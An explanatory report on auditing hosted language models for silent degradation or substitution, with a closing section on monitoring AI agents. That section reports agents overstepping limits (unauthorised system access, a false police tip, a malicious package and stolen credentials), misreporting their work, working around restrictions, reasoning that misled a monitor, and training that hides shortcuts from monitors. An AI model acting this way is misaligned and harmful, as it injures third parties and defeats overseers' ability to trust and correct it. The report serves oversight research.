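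The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff were running a version of Claude Code that included a message-queuing experiment, which made the bug harder to reproduce. Another change, to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

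Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Relaxing the rules would have sped up the search but also exposed the conversations of many people whose answers were fine.

Users were better placed than the tests to notice problems, because millions of them used the public version, with many combinations of long sessions, breaks and unusual requests. But their complaints have a high false-alarm rate, and some users complain whatever the company does. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March 2026 but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. In 2025 it also had no good way to link complaints to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29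 August that year, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Careful users could be misled too. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool uses. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports her finding that from late February the model read fewer files before it started editing and made more mistakes. Laurenzo also estimated that its depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67 percent by late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code (bcherny on the forum Hacker News), replied that a February update had stopped storing the full reasoning in users' files, so part of the apparent fall was probably due to missing data. He also mentioned another February change, which let the model decide how long to reason. The postmortem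 does not list that change as a fault. Missing reasoning text does not explain the drop in file reading as easily. According to InfoQ, the symptoms Laurenzo described closely matched the causes Anthropic later gave.

### How many questions a test needs

Ordinary benchmarks miss faults like these partly because the samples are too small. Suppose a healthy model answers 70 percent of test questions correctly and an impaired one 67 percent, a loss of three points. An operator compares a sample of answers from before a change with a sample from after it, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of questions in each sample is

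*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of correct answers, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent and 0.842 to the 80 percent. With 0.70 and 0.67 it gives about 3,760 questions in each sample. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred.

A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect in an average score. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose misrouting made a correct answer 30 percentage points less likely. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 0.24 points, from 70 to 69.76 percent. Because the formula squares the difference, each sample would need about 574,000 questions. In the worst hour, with 16 percent misrouted, the average would have fallen by 4.8 points, and about 1,500 questions per sample would have been enough. However, the questions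 would have had to take the same route as customers' requests, because questions sent directly to a correctly configured server would have shown no loss at any sample size.

Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because neither version can get an easier set by chance. If only one version is right on 10 percent of the questions, detecting a three-point loss takes about 870 questions instead of 3,760. Detecting a 0.24-point loss would still take about 136,000.

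An operator can detect the fault with far fewer questions by scoring each group of servers separately. The faulty group gets 40 percent right and the others get 70 percent, so about 40 questions per group reveal the difference. Checking many groups produces more false alarms, so the operator needs stronger evidence before flagging any one group. With 125 equal groups, one of them faulty, about 96 questions per group are enough to detect the fault while keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent. That makes 12,000 questions in all, about a fiftieth of the 574,000 needed when all the servers are scored together.

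Engineers could have caught some of the faults without statistics. To find the caching bug, an engineer could have left one session idle for an hour, sent two messages, and checked whether the second request still contained the reasoning produced since the break. A program could detect the compiler bug by running the approximate and exact methods on the same numbers and raising an alarm if they pick different top tokens, although it would have to try the batch sizes that trigger the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts a related criticism of the 2025 postmortem by Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News. Hearn was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and by a plan that relied on more evaluations of the whole model.

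Hearn had a point about any fault that engineers can describe in advance. A targeted test for it is cheaper and faster than an average score, and it also shows what to repair. An average is still useful for detecting large losses that nobody foresaw, but it would have been a poor way to find most of the faults in the table.

### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

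In a continuous production test, the operator sends test questions through the same routing, chips and software as customers' requests, much as Meta does with Ripple. Such a test can fail if sticky routing keeps the test account on the server that answered its first question. All 3,760 questions would then go to one server, which is probably healthy when 0.8 percent of traffic is misrouted. The account therefore has to start new sessions constantly.

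Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. An hourly test at the 5 percent significance level would show a false drop in a healthy system about every 40 hours, since half of the false alarms are apparent improvements. Reducing that to one false drop a year, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point loss in a given hour, would require nearly 10,000 questions per sample. A company that serves millions of people can afford this, and a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time unless the company automatically reverses updates.

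The 2026 faults were a poor test of these remedies because they arose in Claude Code, before requests reached the servers, and questions sent directly to the models would not have exposed them. Anthropic could "immediately confirm" that its servers were unaffected, which suggests that it had become better at checking them, but it had not taken the same care with Claude Code, which many of its customers used.

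In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of tasks, and to measure the effect of each line. It would put changes that might reduce quality through a trial period, then release them gradually. Anthropic also found that its automated code reviewer, running on Opus 4.7, could detect the caching bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not. It is giving the reviewer access to more code.

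The Claude Code team described some of the results three months later in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A designated person must now approve every change to the system prompt, and different models get different prompts. The team was also building tests for model habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. When asked about being sure that a prompt change improves results, Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence". Anthropic's staff still got new features before the public, which is a sensible way to find bugs but means that staff and customers sometimes use different versions. Neither the interview nor the postmortems give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the new tests.

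### Complaints about late disclosure

Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two resolved bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to find them. The full postmortem followed on 17 September. Willison welcomed its detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably.

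The reaction in 2026 was angrier. The postmortem appeared 50 days after the change to reasoning effort. Before then, company representatives had defended the change as a response to feedback and pointed out that the company had announced it in a Claude Code pop-up and in the tool's list of updates, but many users had missed both. Some later said they felt "gaslit", according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre argued in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

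That request seems fair. A notice in mid-March that Anthropic was investigating complaints would not have revealed any secrets, and developers could have checked the tool's work more closely or raised the effort setting themselves. The drawback is that a company that posts a notice for every burst of complaints will raise many false alarms.

Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open. It told Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had "documented in full", and that it had shipped the fixes. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Many users suspected the company had made Claude worse on purpose to save scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied deliberate degradation in both postmortems, writing in the April 2026 one, "We never intentionally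 degrade our models".

Seven weeks later that sentence looked too broad. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers were accusing the company of "secret sabotage". Its documentation for the new model had disclosed that Claude would be less effective on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, and that users would not be notified. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A deliberate limit is not an impairment, and it does not show that the earlier faults were deliberate. But without testing the service independently, a customer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the cause is a hidden limit, a server fault or a cheaper default setting.

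## Testing a hosted language model from outside

A customer who rents a language model sends text to another company's servers and gets text back. The customer cannot see the weights, chips or software, and can judge only from the answers whether the model is still the one the company promised. The problem is especially common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because many rival companies host the same model under the same name. Researchers call each provider's version of a model an endpoint.

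Providers have several reasons to change a model without announcing it. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, makes a model cheaper and faster to run. A provider might also switch to a smaller model at busy times, or retrain the model after users find a way around its safety rules. Other changes are accidental, such as a faulty update or a new chip that rounds numbers differently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

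### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two samples of answers could have come from the same model. One sample comes from the provider. The other comes from a trusted copy of the published weights, or from the same provider at an earlier date. To measure how similar two answers are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the provider returns only plain text. The test statistic is

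*D* = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If both samples come from the same model, *D* is zero on average. Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the provider's model completes it with "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". Within each sample, the two completions match in two positions. Between the samples, the four possible pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, or 1.5 on average. *D* is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

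To see whether chance could produce that value, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new samples and recalculates *D*. There are only three ways to split these four answers into pairs, and two of them give a *D* of 1, so the example is no evidence of a difference. Real tests need more answers; Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, with each answer up to 50 tokens long.

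At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for quantized and watermarked models. (A watermarked model favours certain words so that its owner can later recognise the text.) The test was much worse at detecting the milder change of rounding weights from 32 bits to 16. It always detected a swap for an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters of swaps.

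In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints. At their chosen false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the output of one differed from that of Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and says that no provider learned of the work before publication. The code and data are public, so others can repeat the audit.

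The test also works on closed models if the seller is not the developer, because the tester can buy the second sample from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One of them sold models labelled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 whose answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own models. A customer who buys directly from the developer of a closed model has no second source and can only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

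### One answer to each prompt

A tester who sends the same 25 prompts ten times each is easy to spot. A dishonest provider could pass those requests to the real model while everybody else gets a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that looks like ordinary use:

1. The tester picks 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT and sends each to the provider once.
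2. A trusted copy of the model, on the tester's own hardware, answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The tester scores every answer by how unusual its words are. At each step the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. For each prompt, the tester calculates *r*, the share of the trusted copy's answers that score lower than the provider's, breaking ties at random.

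If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the trusted ones, so the values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. With five prompts, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are perfectly even and give the lowest possible result, 0.017. The values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.56, which an unchanged model would exceed less than 5 percent of the time.

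Scoring words by their rank also reduces one kind of false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged the Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19 percent. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, model equality testing flagged the model in 21 percent of trials.

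### Substituting the model in some requests

When test prompts look natural, the provider treats the tester like any other customer. Suppose a provider sends half of its ordinary traffic to a quantized model but recognises the test prompts and answers them all with the model it advertises. The detection rate then falls to the test's false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the provider cannot recognise the prompts, about half of them also go to the quantized model, which gives the test a chance to detect the substitution.

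Natural prompts don't help against a provider that uses a substitute model for fewer requests. If it chooses those requests at random, the expected difference in both tests shrinks with the square of the share substituted, so detecting substitution in 10 percent of requests takes roughly 100 times as many answers as detecting full substitution. Zhu and colleagues allowed each test 100 answers from the provider, measured detection at shares from zero to 100 percent, and averaged the results.

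| What the provider substituted | Rank-based test, average detection rate | Model equality testing, average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Same model with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

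A test that raised an alarm at random 5 percent of the time would score 5 percent, so both methods were little better than chance at detecting 8-bit Gemma. The hidden prompts were much easier to detect. A test would score 89 percent if it always detected substitution above a share of 11 percent and never below it.

The rank-based test needs a trusted copy of the weights, which rules out closed models. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could serve the advertised model whenever a prompt seemed likely to produce unusual ranks, and substitute another model for the rest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixed traffic with a method that also estimates the share of requests a reseller has substituted.

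### One token in, one token out

A model's written answer leaves out most of the information in its output. Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend slightly on which chip handles a request and which other requests it is processing. The tester therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests made before a given date, and again over several made after it. The test statistic *S* is the average size of the difference between each token's two averages. If one token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.14, *S* is (0.03 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.045. Shuffling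 the requests between the two groups, as in model equality testing, shows whether ordinary fluctuation could explain a difference that large.

The researchers tested 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, though not all for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had no independent record of the providers' changes, so the rates of false alarms and missed changes are unknown. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

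Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes were in open-weight models. A provider can alter its own copy of such a model, and the software around it, even though the published file stays the same.

Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also restrict access further. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

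### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied.

Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours high scores. At a temperature of 1 it often picks lower-scoring tokens, and near zero it almost always picks the leader. If only two tokens are in contention and *A* leads *B* by *d*, the probability of *A* at temperature *T* is

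1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)).

Suppose a tiny change to the model raises *A*'s lead by 0.02. Before the change, *A* led by 2 on an ordinary prompt and was tied on a border input. The last column below shows how many answers a tester must collect before and after the change to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Prompt and temperature | *A* before | *A* after | Answers needed in each sample |
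|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, *T* = 1 | 88.1% | 88.3% | About 377,000 |
| Near-tie, *T* = 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | About 157,000 |
| Ordinary prompt, *T* = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | Too many to be possible |
| Near-tie, *T* = 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% | About 20 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For two tokens, the strength of the signal in each answer is *p*(1 − *p*)(*δ*/*T*)², where *p* is the probability of *A*, *δ* is the change in *A*'s lead, and *T* is the temperature. Lowering the temperature increases (*δ*/*T*)². On an ordinary prompt, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero faster than (*δ*/*T*)² grows, because *p* approaches 1. On a tied prompt, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one-quarter, so the signal grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

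Exact ties should almost never occur between numbers with unlimited digits. In practice they are common, probably because chips round the scores and because small fluctuations between requests push a near-tie one way and then the other. The method has three steps:

1. The tester sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps five that give more than one answer.
2. The tester sends each of the five another 50 times to record how often each answer normally appears.
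3. At every later check, the tester sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that record.

One prompt would not be enough, because a healthy model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the five prompts behave independently, this happens on all five in about one check in 1,024. An hourly test that raised an alarm each time would still produce about nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for a second bad result.

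Partial substitution weakens this test too. If a changed model always answers *A* and handles every request, about eight answers are enough to distinguish it from an even tie. If it handles only 10 percent of requests, the share of *A* answers rises from 50 to just 55 percent, and the tester needs about 1,560 answers. An entirely different model is easier to detect because it may answer with a token that the original never used. With 15 requests in each check, the tester has a 79 percent chance of reaching a model that handles 10 percent of the traffic.

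### What changed in the field, and the cost

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 endpoints (78 percent). They chose the endpoints largely for their low prices. Border inputs depend on the provider as well as the model. In an earlier search, the researchers found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service but none on Amazon's.

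They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints from a separate list of 93, checking each once a day for 23 days, but they did not monitor the 131 endpoints for changes. Eight of the 53 changed, which is equivalent to 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but eight is a small number, and the two studies used different endpoints and rules. An endpoint counted as changed only if it looked normal for at least four days and then abnormal for at least as long, so the study would have missed shorter faults.

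One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. Two other changes involved the same DeepSeek model on two other services and may have been similar replacements. The causes of the remaining five are unknown.

At the monitored endpoints' average prices, hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year. The table below compares the methods at OpenAI's higher prices for GPT-4.1. The benchmark scores come from tests on small open-weight models that the researchers slightly altered, for example by fine-tuning them or deleting some weights. A score is the probability that a test rates an altered model as more different from the original than it rates an unaltered copy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

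| Method | What the tester needs | Benchmark score | Hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | An earlier or trusted sample | 0.67 | $146 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy of the model | Not tested | About $315, plus prompts and hardware |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities (23% of endpoints) | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Border inputs (78% of endpoints) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

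The $315 figure is a rough calculation from 100 answers of 30 tokens each. The B3IT score comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models and some smaller changes. Model equality testing did better at temperature zero on that version than on the earlier one, but reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much as B3IT.

The two cheapest methods are also the easiest for a provider to recognise. Few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. A provider could store the old reply to such a prompt and keep returning it after changing the model. A B3IT tester can switch to new border inputs, since the researchers' laboratory tests found between 105 and 1,182 of them per model among 20,000 prompts. However, the new prompts would still be unusually short. A sensible customer would therefore run a cheap test often and a rank-based test with natural prompts occasionally.

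A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to guess. But the provider has to agree to supply the proof, and a method cited by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Developers that test their hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to test other companies' endpoints, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes such tests. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* warns that customers who choose a host by price and speed may overlook differences in accuracy.

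The verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or another program. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's does, and whether each call follows the required format, since a misplaced bracket can stop an agent from working.

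On 15 November 2025, all 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot's own Kimi K2 Thinking service and all 1,703 from the host Fireworks had the correct format. Fireworks made 13 percent fewer calls, a difference that a check on format alone would have missed. Some of the difference may be chance, because the tests ran at a temperature of 1, at which the same model does not always make the same choice.

A host can get a bad result without cutting corners. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from vLLM, an open-source project whose software many hosts use, describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors. The first attempt with vLLM gave results that the post calls "broken", even though the engineer was using the published model and trying to run it correctly.

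Moonshot AI has since added more tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes one that uses long mathematical answers to expose faults that short benchmarks miss, and another that checks how a host processes images. The company also gives hosts early access to test models so that they can find mistakes before customers do, and works with vLLM and similar projects to fix the causes. It plans to keep a public ranking of hosts.

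Early access and repairs probably help customers more than the ranking does. A host can easily recognise a fixed, public set of prompts and treat them differently from other requests. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it competes with the companies it grades. Publishing the prompts and the scoring code partly offsets this conflict of interest, because a host that disputes its score can rerun the test.

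### When a change is not a fault

Moonshot's tests measure whether a model can do a particular job. The four statistical methods detect only that its output has changed, which may be good or bad for the customer. In the Mistral replacement at Together AI, the new model was larger and more recent and may well have been better at most tasks, but a company that had tuned its prompts to the old one could still have gotten worse results. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably trivial, since only the text attached to the probabilities changed.

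Gao and colleagues tested how closely their measure followed quality on a set of programming problems. Differences between endpoints' answers explained about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs gave very different answers but had nearly the same accuracy, often because both were almost always wrong, in different ways.

If a tester records the baseline while a model is faulty, the tests will miss the fault and then raise an alarm when the provider fixes it. Log-probability tracking and B3IT could also miss harmful changes that don't affect the first token, such as a provider making answers shorter at busy times. Neither method would have detected the 2026 faults in Claude Code. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses a related gap with a test of whether a provider delivers the reasoning effort that a customer has bought.

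Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their test as a trigger for closer investigation. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a customer with one endpoint would get a real alarm about every 14 months, which is rare enough to run several hundred questions from its own work on the new version each time. Without an alarm, the customer knows at most that the model is probably the same as before. If a shop chose that model to answer delivery questions in English and now wants it to handle complaints in Finnish, the old results provide little evidence of whether it can, so the shop needs new test questions.

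## Watching AI agents while they work

A business can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent acts through software tools and may have sent an email or deleted a file before anybody looks. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and nobody at the company noticed for ten weeks.

An operator can catch such problems sooner by monitoring an agent's actions, its written reasoning, and its activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce as it works.

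### What each signal can show

An agent acts by writing a command, such as a web request or a change to a file, which ordinary software carries out. A monitor can check the command before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any command it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

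Logs of an agent's actions are the best evidence of what it did, and whoever runs the tools can keep these logs. They are weaker evidence of the agent's reasons. A command that deletes 400 files may be what the user asked for, and a harmful project can consist of steps that all look routine.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes learn of a plan before the agent carries it out. The reasoning can contradict what the agent tells the user. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests were converted. Zhang, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading monitoring, each in about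 2 percent of sessions.

Those rates are high enough for alarms to be useful. If 2 percent of sessions are bad, a monitor with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about two correct alarms for every false one. At the rate of one in a thousand assumed earlier for vehicle trips, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

A model's activations can contain information that it does not write down. Suppose engineers record two neurons while a model follows a task's rules and while it breaks them. The neurons average 1 and 2 when it follows the rules, and 3 and 1 when it breaks them. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives 2 and −1, so the engineers score each step as twice the first neuron minus the second. Steps that follow the rules then score 0 on average and steps that break them score 5, so the engineers set the alarm threshold halfway between,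 at 2.5. A new step with values of 2.5 and 1 scores 4 and raises an alarm. Real detectors combine thousands of neurons, but many work in much the same way.

A high score from a detector that reads a model's activations shows only that the model's internal state resembles the examples of rule-breaking that engineers used to build the detector. If all those examples came from programming, the detector may fail on a task that involves email. Reading activations also requires access to the running model, so a customer who rents a closed model cannot do it.

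### Impaired, or working well at the wrong thing

An agent is impaired if, for example, a corrupted weight makes it misread a number in an invoice that a healthy copy would read correctly. Other agents do harm while working properly, often because they are good at getting around obstacles. One way to tell the difference is to give a known healthy copy the same task from the same point, several times. If the healthy copy does the same thing, replacing a chip or restoring an earlier configuration will not help.

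Anthropic ran tests of this kind after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. One model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that session, it usually continued the attack, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. In the terms used here, the test environment was impaired and the models misbehaved. Correcting the configuration is a small job, but making a model act less recklessly requires changing its training.

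Comparing a model with its baseline works well for detecting impairment, but it does little to detect misbehaviour that the model has had since its release. Every test in the previous section would correctly show no change. A monitor for misbehaviour instead needs a description of acceptable conduct, and somebody has to work out what to include in it.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

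Late on 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

Police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The check that worked was therefore the receiving website's spam screening.

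Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ by a day). The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay passed before Anthropic knew about the submission, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would not have shortened that part.

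The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In another, a model that could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website ran its own commands on the university's server. A different model took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Models also used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

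The company found these cases through a review, begun in July, of its models' past activity, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Such reviews are slow, as Anthropic's search for the earlier break-ins shows. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or session records, but missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. Staff found that batch in August, seven months after the incident, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

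The four incidents consisted of seven runs. A monitor that raised a false alarm on one transcript in a million would produce about 480 false alarms across the roughly 481 million transcripts, alongside the seven real cases. People can read 480 transcripts, so that would be a good monitor. A monitor that raised a false alarm on one transcript in a thousand would produce about 481,000.

Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It thinks the model in Philadelphia was only producing example content and did not mean to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and if so, a monitor looking for signs of deceit might have missed the tip.

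The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a crude but sensible fallback. It also stops harmless tests, and testing a model offline shows less about how it would behave online. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests, but its engineers already knew those cases, so the result gives little idea of how well the tools would work on new ones.

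### Reasoning that misled a monitor

The most serious of the earlier incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

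In July Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it thought it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The same model was much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic's researchers showed it single pieces of evidence from the session on their own. When they edited the session to make a simulation less likely, the model acknowledged more possible harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The activations gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

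Anthropic then tried several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught all three reliably. The filters that come with Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would also have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The sample is small, and even if the incidents had been selected at random, catching all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent.

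An operator could reduce this risk by having one monitor judge the actions and their results without seeing the agent's explanation, and a second monitor judge everything, including the explanation. A person could then review any case where the two disagree. The first monitor would raise more false alarms when the agent really is in a simulation, where an attack is harmless and the agent's explanation is true.

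Training can also remove the evidence that a reasoning monitor depends on. This could happen if a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as deleting a test it cannot pass, and accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

If training penalizes a model when its written reasoning reveals a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and leaving it out may be easier to learn.

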